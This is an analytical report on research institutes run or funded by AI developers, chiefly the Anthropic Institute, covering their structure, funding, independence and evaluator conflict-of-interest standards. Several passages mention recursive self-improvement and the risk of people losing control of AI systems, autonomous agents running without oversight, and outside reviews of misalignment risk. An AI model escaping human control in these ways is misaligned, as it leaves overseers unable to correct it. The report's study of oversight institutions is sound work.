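# Research institutes inside AI companies: structure, independence and influence on policy

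## What a lab-affiliated institute is

Several AI companies run or fund research institutes that study AI's risks and social effects and give governments evidence for writing rules. These institutes are called "lab-affiliated" because people in the field call AI companies "labs". For example, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, launched the Anthropic Institute in March 2026.

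Lab-affiliated institutes can be useful to governments because frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) have information that governments mostly lack. A developer knows what data it trained a model on, what safety problems its staff ran into and how the model did on internal tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which an international group of experts reviews the evidence for policymakers, treats this gap as a separate obstacle from the immature science, since officials would still lack much of the data even if researchers could measure AI risks well. Leading companies also keep systems in-house that are more capable than anything the public can use. As *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains, regulating these systems is nearly circular, because a regulator needs facts such as the computing power behind a system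 to show that a law covers it, but has no authority to demand those facts until it has shown that the law does.

Much of what outsiders know comes from documents that the developers write. A safety framework sets out in advance how a company will assess its models' risks and what it will do, such as restricting access, once a model reaches a given level of capability. These frameworks vary in the risks they cover and in what triggers action. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its test results and safeguards. A risk report assesses the danger from a developer's models together, which can include models that only its own staff use. Two state laws on frontier AI, SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, require large developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers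 Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues for a similar split, with high-level or redacted summaries for the public and the sensitive detail for regulators and trusted third parties.

The company that holds the information also has a financial stake in what governments do with it. For example, a developer can lose customers if a rule requires it to test longer before release and a less cautious competitor escapes the rule. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology differs from most other global problems scientists study, because the industry that governments might regulate in response to the evidence also generates and controls the data. Its cases come mostly from social media, so applying the argument to AI developers relies partly on analogy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which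 a group of experts wrote at the request of the state's governor, adds that a company's internal research on the effects of its technology can widen the gap in knowledge between the company and everyone else, because only people with access to the data learn from it. An institute inside a developer therefore helps a government only through what it releases.

### The definition and its neighbours

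An affiliated institute is a research or policy body that a developer owns, controls or mainly funds. A department of the company counts as owned. A separate organisation counts as controlled if, for example, the company appoints its board or can stop its publications. A body counts as mainly funded if more than half its income comes from the company, or from several developers combined. The definition does not depend on the quality of the work, which may be good or poor whether or not an institute is affiliated.

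Within the company, the teams most similar to an institute are the technical safety teams, which work on the models themselves. Anthropic's Alignment team, according to Anthropic's *Research*, studies the risks of AI models and develops ways to keep future ones "helpful, honest, and harmless". The team mainly works to make models behave better, while an institute mainly produces knowledge for people outside the company. This work can overlap. The Societal Impacts team, which is part of the Anthropic Institute, studies how AI affects people and, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, also uses its findings to change Claude's behaviour and the company's products.

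A public policy team argues for the company's positions to governments, while an institute is supposed to start from a question it cannot yet answer. The policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June is typical of a policy team's work. It opens with the company's mission and principles, then sets out its priorities on model safety, young users, the workforce and energy. Anthropic drew roughly the same distinction between the two when it announced its institute and the expansion of its policy team in a single post. The institute would report on what the company was learning, while the policy team would cover areas where the company "has defined priorities and perspectives", including export controls and data-centre infrastructure. The division may be less clear in practice to an official who hears from both in the same week.

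An independent evaluator is an outside organisation that assesses a developer's models or safety practices. Having access to the developer's non-public information does not make it an affiliate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) focuses on third-party assessments that use such information, and expects the information to matter more over time. Some evaluators now work on the developer's premises. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot with four embedded evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their staff have access close to an employee's but answer to their own organisations. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which implies that the evaluators are meant to remain outsiders.

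Much of the difference between a lab-affiliated institute and an outside research group is who chooses the questions. In spring 2026 Anthropic let METR and university groups at Stanford and Oxford design their own studies of how people use Claude, each drawing on roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups saw only aggregated results, and Anthropic kept limited rights to review what they wrote. In explaining the decision, the company acknowledged that the analyses labs publish "often answer the lab's questions" and not those of outside researchers. The same is true of an affiliated institute's work by default, even when its figures are accurate.

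A government AI institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute, is part of the state and publicly funded, so it is not lab-affiliated. A university centre belongs to its university, and a modest grant from an AI developer doesn't change that. Some developers fund outside research on a large scale. In *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), for example, Anthropic committed $200 million to external research on how society can prepare for AI's economic effects, and listed the areas it would prioritise. If company grants came to make up most of a university centre's budget, it would meet the definition of an affiliated institute, even if it kept the university's name.

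Public funding or a university affiliation does not guarantee that an institute will last. *AI Governance* (2026) notes that the American government dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute in less than two years, and that Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied risks to human survival, in 2024. The paper also criticises industry-funded bodies for gravitating towards consensus. It makes these points while proposing its own institution, however, and one closure in each category is weak evidence for a general rule, since Britain's counterpart to the American institute is still operating.

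### Four forms

Affiliated institutes differ in their legal status and funding. The simplest form is the in-house institute, a unit of the company that has no separate legal existence and so cannot hold its own funds or own its data. The Anthropic Institute is one; SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) described it at its launch as "a business unit". Anthropic itself is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' returns. Its purpose, according to Anthropic's Public Benefit Report (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This status gives directors a good justification for spending money on an institute that earns nothing, but it gives the institute no rights against them.

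A company can instead pay for a separate body. The clearest example is the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, an American grant-making nonprofit that the tobacco company Philip Morris International funded in full under a pledge running from 2018 to 2023. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, the foundation described itself as "operated free from the control or influence of any third party". It has since changed its name, and according to Tobacco Tactics' *Global Action to End Smoking*, it still operates mostly on investments built up with the tobacco company's money. A legally separate body can therefore depend completely on a company's money, and it can remain dependent on that money after the payments end.

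Several companies can also share the cost. The Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers set up in 2023 to work on safety practices and exchange information about risks, is funded by fees from its member firms, whose representatives sit on its board. Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* rules out lobbying, although the forum's American tax status, 501(c)(6), which is the one for trade associations, allows it. Having several funders makes it hard for any single developer to dictate a finding, but this safeguard does not help where the members' interests coincide, such as on the cost of a new testing rule.

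In the last form, industry and government fund the institute together. The standard example is the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor vehicle industry chartered it in 1980, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019), and Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* describes the funding from the two sides as typically balanced. It is a borderline case under the definition because industry supplies about half the money, not clearly more. It still belongs in the comparison because losing industry's half would threaten its existence.

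AI has nothing quite like it yet. The nearest thing is the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026) reported that OpenAI made the pledge in February 2026. The fund makes grants for work on keeping AI systems to their intended aims. It has no research staff of its own to pressure, so any influence would have to come through the choice of grants.

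### Two hard cases

A nonprofit whose largest donor holds shares in a developer falls outside the definition if the developer does not own, control or fund it, even though the donor grows richer when the developer does. The donor's shares still create a conflict of interest, a situation in which a secondary interest, such as money, could distort judgment about a primary one, such as accurate findings. How much this conflict affects the nonprofit depends on the donor's power over its work. If the donor also controls the developer, as a founder with most of the votes would, one person directs both organisations, and it would be pedantic to call the nonprofit unaffiliated.

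The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier models, is close to the border of this definition. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI and left in October 2024, announced it in January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). It raised $7.5 million, and The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that some of this came from employees of AI companies. Such employees often hold shares in their employers, but these donors were funding closer scrutiny of those companies. A definition that counted every shareholder's gift as company money would group AVERI with developers' own research departments, so it is better to leave AVERI outside the definition and ask who its donors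 are.

A professor can join a lab-affiliated institute without making their university an affiliated institute, because the definition applies to organisations, not people. For example, Anton Korinek, an economics professor at the University of Virginia, took leave to join the Anthropic Institute and lead research on how AI could reshape economic activity. Work that a professor does for the institute during such a leave is the institute's work. If someone in this position signs an article with only their university title, readers need to know who was paying them at the time.

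Authors do not always reveal their ties to companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined a widely noticed article that called for AI policy to be based on science and evidence, and found that five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI and data companies that future rules might affect. The article's argument may still have been sound, but a legislator would have wanted to know about these ties.

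### The two questions

The first question about any lab-affiliated institute is whether it can report findings that hurt its owner, such as those that would give customers a reason to leave or a regulator a reason to act against that company in particular. Publishing alarming findings is not enough to show that it can. The Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself* uses previously unpublished company data to trace progress towards recursive self-improvement, the stage at which an AI system could design and develop its own successor without human help. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, although the article cautions that counting lines of code overstates the gain in productivity. It also warns that full recursive self-improvement could raise the risk of people losing control of AI systems. An outsider could not have obtained these figures,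 but Anthropic could also use them to advertise Claude as a programming tool.

The other question is whether lawmakers should give weight to the owner's proposals, which may draw on the institute's research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), links to the Institute's work on recursive self-improvement when he writes that AI now produces most of the code at major AI companies. He judges the measures that Anthropic has backed so far, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, to be "not enough". A developer that asks for stricter rules may have seen a danger before anyone else could. It may also want rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. Or it may want preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, so that a mild federal statute could displace stricter ones in California and New York.

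## How the Anthropic Institute and comparable units are organised

Anthropic formed the Anthropic Institute mostly from people it already employed. On March 11, 2026, it placed three of its research teams under Jack Clark, a company co-founder whose new title was Head of Public Benefit. Field reported in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight* that the institute started with about 30 staff and that Clark expected the number to double every year.

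### Teams and leadership

The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what current models can do, especially where their abilities could be dangerous. In one project, according to SiliconANGLE, it had Claude scan the Firefox browser's code for security flaws and then tested whether the model could work out how to exploit them on its own. In March 2026, the Societal Impacts team published what nearly 81,000 users had told it about their hopes and fears for AI. The Economic Research team tracks AI's effect on jobs and the wider economy. Its most regular product is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of figures on how people in different countries and sectors use AI tools.

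The teams merged into the Anthropic Institute have kept their own identities. In December 2026 Anthropic's research index still listed them separately, with 39 posts from the Frontier Red Team, 30 from Societal Impacts and 28 from Economics, including work from before the merger. *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the American economy in 2030, appears at the Institute's web address but under the Economics team's name. So far the Institute looks more like a shared leadership and publishing programme for existing teams than a new laboratory.

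The Institute has also hired from outside. Matt Botvinick, a former senior director of research at Google DeepMind, leads work on AI and the rule of law. Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, joined to connect the economists' work to model training. A small analytical staff brings the teams' work together. When advertising for these analysts, Anthropic called the Institute an "externally-facing function within Anthropic" and said the analysts would write memos for the company's leaders and the public. Suggested projects included gathering experts and drawing up options for governments whose economies start growing by more than 10% a year, and testing ways for AI systems to regulate AI companies.

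Clark had run Anthropic's public policy team for more than five years before taking the job. He told Field that in the previous year he had concentrated more on matters such as California's SB 53 than on AI research and development. Sarah Heck, previously head of external affairs, took over the policy team, which had tripled in size during 2025. The company therefore gave research and advocacy separate heads, but the new head of research had been its chief advocate until that day. His experience probably helps the Institute choose questions that legislators care about, but it also means that he arrived with positions to defend.

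The Institute and the policy team still share some work. Six days after the launch, Anthropic (2026) advertised for a communications lead to design the Institute's publishing strategy with the policy and editorial teams. The lead would also coordinate with the wider company "to keep messaging aligned", while preserving the Institute's distinct voice. Most companies coordinate their publicity in this way. Policy staff help to decide how the Institute presents its work and to whom, but the advertisement does not give them any power to change a finding.

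In August 2026 Anthropic gave its policy side a more senior leader, naming Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first Chief Global Affairs Officer, in charge of policy and government relations worldwide. Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, reported that he would answer to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. The announcement mentions neither Heck nor the Institute, so it does not show whether Heck now reports to him. Clark appears to have kept his role. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, called him the Institute's head in July. Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026) interviewed him in September for *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*, which gave his title as head of public benefit in the caption to an April photograph.

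### The agenda of May 2026

The agenda that Anthropic (2026) published on May 7 divides the Institute's questions into four areas. The first, economic diffusion, covers who adopts AI, how it affects productivity and jobs, and how societies could share the gains. One question is how anyone will become an expert if AI takes over the junior work through which paralegals and analysts learn their trade. Another is whether AI companies and governments could together slow the spread of AI in a particular sector, much as a central bank restrains inflation with interest rates, and whether the public would benefit.

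The second area, threats and resilience, concerns AI abilities that can be used for both good and harm. A model that gets better at biology also gets better at designing biological weapons, and one that gets better at programming also gets better at hacking. The Institute asks whether AI favours attackers over defenders in such fields, and how regulators and insurers, who respond over years, can keep up with AI abilities that advance in months. It also asks what the AI equivalent of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow would be. Such a hotline might have to connect companies as well as states.

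Under "AI systems in the wild", the Societal Impacts team studies what happens to people's beliefs and critical thinking when much of the population consults the same few models. This area also includes the law of autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agenda suggests looking to naval law on abandoned ships for hints on how to treat an agent that runs without human oversight.

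The last area is AI-driven research and development, especially the use of AI to build better AI. The Institute asks how to measure the speed of AI research, which measurements would give early warning of recursive self-improvement, and who should have the power to slow it down. It also proposes a "fire drill" to test how the leaders of AI companies, their boards and governments would make decisions in such an emergency.

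Several of these questions could have answers that Anthropic would not like. A finding that heavy chatbot use weakens critical thinking would reflect badly on its main product, and a case for slowing adoption in some sector would work against its sales. Most of the questions are about AI in general, though, so a bad answer would affect all developers alike. None of them is about whether Anthropic's race with its competitors makes AI more dangerous, or whether the company should have released a particular model.

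The 2030 model contains bad news of this kind. It treats each job as a bundle of tasks and assumes that AI leaves some alone, helps with some and takes over others. In the model, unemployment stays within its historical range as long as growth is below about twice its normal rate. If growth is faster than in any economy in history, society becomes far richer, but wages and job prospects get worse for knowledge workers. Anthropic published this result although it sells the technology that would cause the harm. The result also gives investors reason to think the technology may be worth an enormous amount.

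#### What the Institute promised to release

The agenda commits the Institute to three kinds of release. It will publish more detailed and more frequent figures from the Economic Index as an early warning of disruption to jobs. It will publish research on which parts of society most need investment to withstand AI-enabled security threats. It will also give more detail on how much AI tools have sped up Anthropic's own work, and the article *When AI builds itself* has since provided some of this detail. These commitments are useful because outsiders can check them. But the agenda sets no dates or minimum contents, except for monthly results from a survey on AI and work, and the company calls it "a living agenda" that it will revise as it learns.

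Anthropic also states that the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes". Its first example is the release of data it would otherwise have kept to itself, such as the Economic Index. Its second is a change in how it releases technology, based on analyses of cyber threats that fed into Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a restricted model so they could secure their software. The Economic Index is more than a year older than the Institute, so it is evidence of what the teams could achieve before the merger, not of what the new structure added. Glasswing is better evidence because it affected who could use a valuable product, but the agenda does not explain how much the analyses influenced the decision.

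Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist, told a Harvard forum in September that he also wanted to help the company see the "public benefit versus commercial trade-offs" in its own decisions (The Harvard Crimson, *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI*, 2026). His team is testing whether Anthropic can steer its technology towards helping workers and away from replacing them, though he did not know whether this was possible. If it is, it may cost Anthropic money, because some customers buy AI in order to employ fewer people. The company's response would then be good evidence of how much influence its economists have.

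#### The role of the Trust

Anthropic developed the agenda with "staff across Anthropic" and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose most of its directors. It expects the Institute's work to become an increasingly important input for the trustees. This gives the Institute an audience outside ordinary management, which few corporate research units have. However, it is unclear how much the trustees contributed to the agenda, and the company does not say that they can order a study or overrule an executive who wants to stop one. It also does not say which staff took part, so they could have included people from sales or policy.

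Cuéllar's career shows how close these bodies are. He was a trustee from January 2026 until August, including while the Trust was helping with the agenda. He may not have worked on the agenda himself, but within three months of its publication he moved directly from the Trust, which was supposed to look at it from outside, to running the company's policy work. That job gives him an interest in how governments receive the results.

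### What the public documents leave out

The launch announcement, the agenda and the Institute's own web page give no budget. As a rough guess, thirty people paid about the $295,000 to $345,000 advertised for analysts would cost around $10 million a year in wages, before shares and computing power. Anthropic's $200 million for economic research is separate, since the company has not described it as the Institute's money.

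Computing power may matter more than salaries, because testing a frontier model can take a lot of it. Clark told Field that, outside the training of its main models, Anthropic divides its computing power week by week according to "what seems most important". The Institute has no fixed share. Clark did not expect any conflicts. But under this system, managers who disliked a line of research could hold it back without forbidding it, by giving the computing power to another team for a few months. They might sincerely believe that the other team's work was more urgent.

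The same documents do not give the Institute the right to publish findings without the company's consent. The company promised at the launch that the Institute would report "candidly" and in the agenda that it would publish its findings, but both are statements of intention. When Field asked what would happen if the research made Anthropic look bad, Clark answered that the co-founders had "similar values" about disclosure and that he and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had agreed on its importance in a conversation the week before. There is no reason to doubt this, but an understanding between two colleagues would lapse if either of them left or changed his mind.

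These documents also do not protect the Institute's staff from dismissal over a finding, or name anyone to settle disputes between researchers and executives. The trustees would be natural candidates, but nothing Anthropic has published about the Institute gives them that job. These gaps may only reflect how quickly Anthropic put the unit together. The company may also have internal rules that it does not publish, but outside readers cannot rely on rules they cannot see.

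The announcement of Cuéllar's appointment does not settle any of these points. In October the company made two further changes to its structure. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that would hold 5% of the company's shares, if stockholders approved, and could receive more as the company grew in value. The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary, and the company suggested using it for large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. Neither would give the Institute its own income.

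The other change is in who controls Anthropic. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of a planned stock-market listing, would give 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters to a separate company whose members will initially be the co-founders, including Clark. He therefore has a standing that no hired research director could match, and another executive would find it hard to push him aside. His seniority protects the Institute's staff as long as he agrees with them, but he also belongs to the group that the Institute would have to confront if its findings went against the company.

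### Units at other developers

Other developers organise similar work differently. OpenAI has an economic research team and a chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, who is on leave from Duke University. In September 2025 its economists published a study of about 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations, with Hitzig among the authors. Chatterji has written that publishing quickly lets policymakers and business leaders act "while the window for making decisions is still open", according to Tiku. Speed is useful when the technology changes every few months, but it leaves outside economists less time to check a result before officials use it. OpenAI has also closed several research teams that worked on long-term safety.

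Google divides the work between the parent company and Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. In 2024, philosophers and social scientists at DeepMind led a long study of the ethics of AI assistants with academics from several universities. In 2026 Google hired the economist Alexander Imas, who is on leave from the University of Chicago. In July the company released a report finding that AI was helping workers, not replacing them, and Tiku notes that major news outlets repeated this in their headlines. The finding may be correct, and McCrory said something similar about the data so far. It was also the most convenient answer for a company that sells AI to employers, and its rapid spread shows how much authority a developer's figures have when few others exist.

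Microsoft has several comparable units. Microsoft Research, a laboratory founded in 1991, publishes in academic journals and at conferences. In 2025 its researchers used about 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to estimate which occupations AI could affect most. The Office of Responsible AI writes rules for Microsoft's products and reports on them each year. The AI Economy Institute, which Microsoft set up in 2025, is the most similar to the Anthropic Institute, at least in name. It publishes estimates of how quickly AI is spreading in different countries.

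Meta's research has been mainly technical. Its Fundamental AI Research laboratory, founded in 2013, became known for publishing its work openly. Since 2025 the laboratory has belonged to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds the company's models. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to product work. The company's best-known social research was about its platforms rather than AI models. Company staff and outside academics jointly studied how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the 2020 American election.

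The Frontier Model Forum is the main jointly funded body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its executive director and staff do not work for any one developer. It publishes technical reports and short briefs on subjects such as how to test models for dangerous abilities. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to tell one another about weaknesses and threats they had found in their models. This exchange is confidential, which lets members speak frankly but makes it of little use to a government that wants the facts.

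Because member firms sit on its board, the forum is well placed to describe practices that its members already share or are willing to adopt. A report that named one member and criticised its practices would be awkward for the others, who might be criticised next. The forum may therefore be less free to publish such criticism than an in-house institute with a determined head, even though it is legally separate from the firms that fund it.

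| Body | Legal seat | Reporting line | Funder | Stated publication policy | Public outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Institute | Unit of Anthropic | Jack Clark, Head of Public Benefit | Anthropic | Will report "candidly" on what it learns; promises three kinds of data release | Economic Index, 2030 scenarios, security research, user surveys |
| OpenAI's economic research | Team within OpenAI | Chief economist, within company management | OpenAI | Publish quickly, while decisions are still open | Studies of how people use ChatGPT |
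| Google and Google DeepMind | Teams within Google | Company management | Google | Provide more data for decision makers | Report on AI use at work, study of the ethics of AI assistants |
| Microsoft's research and policy units | Units within Microsoft | Company management | Microsoft | Academic publication at Microsoft Research | Occupation study, estimates of AI's spread, annual responsible AI report |
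| Meta's Fundamental AI Research | Laboratory within Meta | Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | Open research, its founding principle | Mostly technical papers and models |
| Frontier Model Forum | Separate nonprofit trade association | Executive director, under a board of member firms | Member firms' fees | Publishes shared practices; keeps exchanges about threats among members | Technical reports and briefs |

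The publication policies in the table all describe what an organisation prefers to do, and none would let a researcher publish against the funder's wishes. Anthropic differs from the others mainly in putting economics, social research and tests of dangerous abilities under one senior person and publishing a list of research questions. Critics can therefore compare what the Institute set out to study with what it eventually released, which is much harder for a company whose research has no common agenda.

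### The case for working inside the company

Anthropic argues that the Institute should be in-house because researchers have to be close to frontier models to understand them. The company had long said this about technical safety research, and in the agenda it extends the argument to the study of AI's effects on security, the economy and society. Staff can see a new ability months before the public does. They can also watch how AI affects a workplace that adopts it earlier and more completely than almost any other, because their own colleagues use it.

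This advantage is large for questions about the speed of AI research, because the relevant records exist only inside a few companies, but smaller for questions about the labour market. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May 2026, told Tiku that when policymakers approached her for answers at a summit in India, she had to explain that a worker's conversations with ChatGPT provide only partial information. They do not show whether an employer is about to replace an outsourced worker with an AI agent. McCrory's observation that Claude has not automated every task in any occupation has the same weakness, because an employer can cut jobs long before every task is automated. Payroll and employment records are better evidence for such questions, and AI developers do not own them.

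The other advantage is access to decisions. Staff can raise a problem with a model while the plans are still open, rather than asking the company from outside to delay or restrict it. The company may also listen more readily to people whose loyalty it trusts. If the Frontier Red Team's findings can change who receives a model with dangerous hacking skills, presenting them at one meeting may do more good than publishing papers for a year.

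Anthropic also gives a financial reason for keeping safety research and similar work inside the company, saying the work has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". Clark told Field that safety research is "a profit center" because research that helps businesses trust Anthropic helps it sell. This is a good reason to expect the Institute to survive a bad year, when a company might cut a unit that only cost money. But it doesn't protect a study showing that businesses should trust Claude less, which would be just as valuable to the public but, on Clark's reasoning, would lose the company money.

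However, the people who see the data also work for managers who can redirect them. Brad Carson, a former university president who chairs a political group backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI firms, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. He would not name the companies, so nobody can check the claim or tell whether Anthropic was among them. His group's backers give him little reason to embarrass the industry, which makes the claim somewhat more credible. He added that he did not really blame the companies, since they are "not in the business of truth-telling".

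Managers can also affect research without blocking a paper. An economist who hopes to see next month's data has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever grants access to it. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that even the prospect of a job at an AI company can narrow the questions academics ask and the policies they recommend. He said most of the people on his former floor at MIT could imagine working for Anthropic one day. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI and work, expected the economists hired by Google and Anthropic to press for the release of more data. But she worried that the public would lose some of the few experts it trusts if they could no longer speak freely.

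Both sides could be right, because having researchers inside a company may improve its decisions while making its publications less reliable. Outsiders can't easily judge whether decisions improve, because they mostly hear about the cases where researchers succeed. Anthropic can announce that researchers persuaded it to hold back a model, as it did with Glasswing, but if they fail, the model is released as planned and the public learns of the disagreement only if someone leaks it.

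## What independence consists of

A research body can be independent of a developer in one way and dependent on it in another. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses AI models, took no payment from Anthropic for evaluating Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release. But it worked mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, had ten business days of access to the model, and let Anthropic review and edit its summary before METR signed off on the final text. Some readers might not consider the evaluation independent, because Anthropic could change the summary.

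Six components cover most of what people mean by independence. An institute can have any one without the others, and outsiders can check for each if the institute publishes the terms it operates under.

| Component | Observable test |
|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Can the body start a study that the developer has not approved, and has it ever done so? |
| Money | How much of its income would it lose if the developer stopped paying, and does any payment depend on the findings? |
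| Staff and their future jobs | Do the people who write the findings own shares in the developer, and have they recently worked for it or discussed a job there? |
| Access to evidence | Can the body run its own tests and read original records, or does it see only what the developer selects? |
| Publication | Does a written agreement let the body publish by a fixed date without the developer's consent? |
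| Security of existence | Can the developer close the body or reassign its staff without anyone else's agreement? |

A developer that chooses the research questions seldom needs to suppress an answer, so its control over them is easy to overlook. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier developers largely decide what outside evaluators assess, who does the testing and how much the public sees.

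Evaluators disagree about what financial independence requires. Apollo Research, in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), says that it generally asks for a fair market price for its work, but refuses any payment that depends on the outcome and any other grant from a company it evaluates. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* instead caps funding from for-profit developers at 10% of the organisation's yearly revenue. Apollo's rule stops a developer from paying for a particular result, but a developer that dislikes the result could still hire a different evaluator next time. FAR.AI's cap reduces the pressure this creates, because the organisation could lose all its for-profit developer clients and survive.

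Access to evidence depends on who controls the equipment as well as who may see the results. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied twelve African projects that evaluated AI systems or the methods for testing them. In one of them, Kenya's AI safety institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for an international test in 2025. According to the published reports, the institutes leading the exercise ran those tasks. The scoring also followed the leaders' methods, so Kenya had no documented way to repeat the test itself. The researchers rated only two of the twelve projects as highly independent, and both controlled their resources as well as their designs. The researchers acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to repeat a test.

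### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI evaluators have. Their professional codes require both independence in fact, meaning that nothing distorts the auditor's judgment, and independence in appearance, meaning that a reasonable and informed outsider would have no good reason to suspect that anything does. An auditor who owns shares in a client therefore breaks the rules even if the audit is flawless.

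An auditor's independence in fact is a state of mind, which outsiders cannot inspect and the auditor may not be able to inspect either. Kalkar and colleagues point to research on forensic scientists, whose expectations can affect what they notice in the evidence even when they don't intend to mislead. The accounting profession therefore regulates circumstances that people can check, such as shareholdings, family ties and discussions about a job. This can seem unfair to an honest auditor, and strict rules exclude some knowledgeable people who would have judged fairly.

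The appearance of independence matters less when outsiders can check the finding. If an institute publishes its data and code, a sceptical economist can repeat the analysis and ignore who paid for it. Outsiders cannot repeat work that uses a developer's private records, so readers have to rely on what they know about the researchers and the terms they worked under.

A review can also have one kind of independence without the other. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October 2026 review of part of its risk report. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review may well have been independent in fact, but readers know what happened only because METR described it, and a company that doesn't use its veto in one review can still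 use it in the next.

### AEF-1

The most detailed attempt to write such rules for AI is AEF-1, a standard for independent outside evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published on December 4, 2025. Transluce, one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, founded and chairs the Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, according to Transluce's *Governance*. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the other founding members include METR, AVERI and the research organisation RAND, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

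AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, the evaluator needs to be able to send the model open-ended queries and, ideally, examine its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and how results are presented. These conditions mostly concern evidence and publication.

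The provisions on conflicts of interest prohibit the company whose system is being evaluated from exercising "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". A competitor of that company may own part of the evaluator, but the evaluator must disclose the stake. A checklist includes the question of whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or one of its direct competitors. More generally, the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts clearly.

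In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum added an open letter on evaluators who work inside companies, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which is stricter in some respects. Under its conditions, frontier developers should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them, and evaluators should accept no reward that depends on their findings. The letter also calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that gives evaluators confidence they will still have an income after an unflattering report. Its more than 100 initial signatories included Miles Brundage of AVERI and Stephen Casper of Harvard.

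### Bak-Coleman's objections

The most detailed criticism of these rules comes from Joe Bak-Coleman, who also co-wrote *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. His first post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), appeared on November 28 and mapped the ties between AI companies, charities and the Forum's twelve members. People involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1 in reply. He read it and, on December 3, published *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which argues that the standard leaves large gaps.

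Bak-Coleman's clearest objection is that the employment question covers only current employment. Someone who left a company last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer "No". He gives the example of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), where one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. He also names Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and is credited in a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, and Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report on one of its models. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

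This objection seems right, and the gap would be easy to close. Declaring a past job is a very small burden on an evaluator, so a four-year rule would not shrink the small pool of people who can do this work. Job talks call for a stronger rule. American accountants who discuss a job with a client during an audit must tell their firm and leave the audit team until the matter is settled. METR did at least disclose the talks in its own report, though the checklist's question did not require it to.

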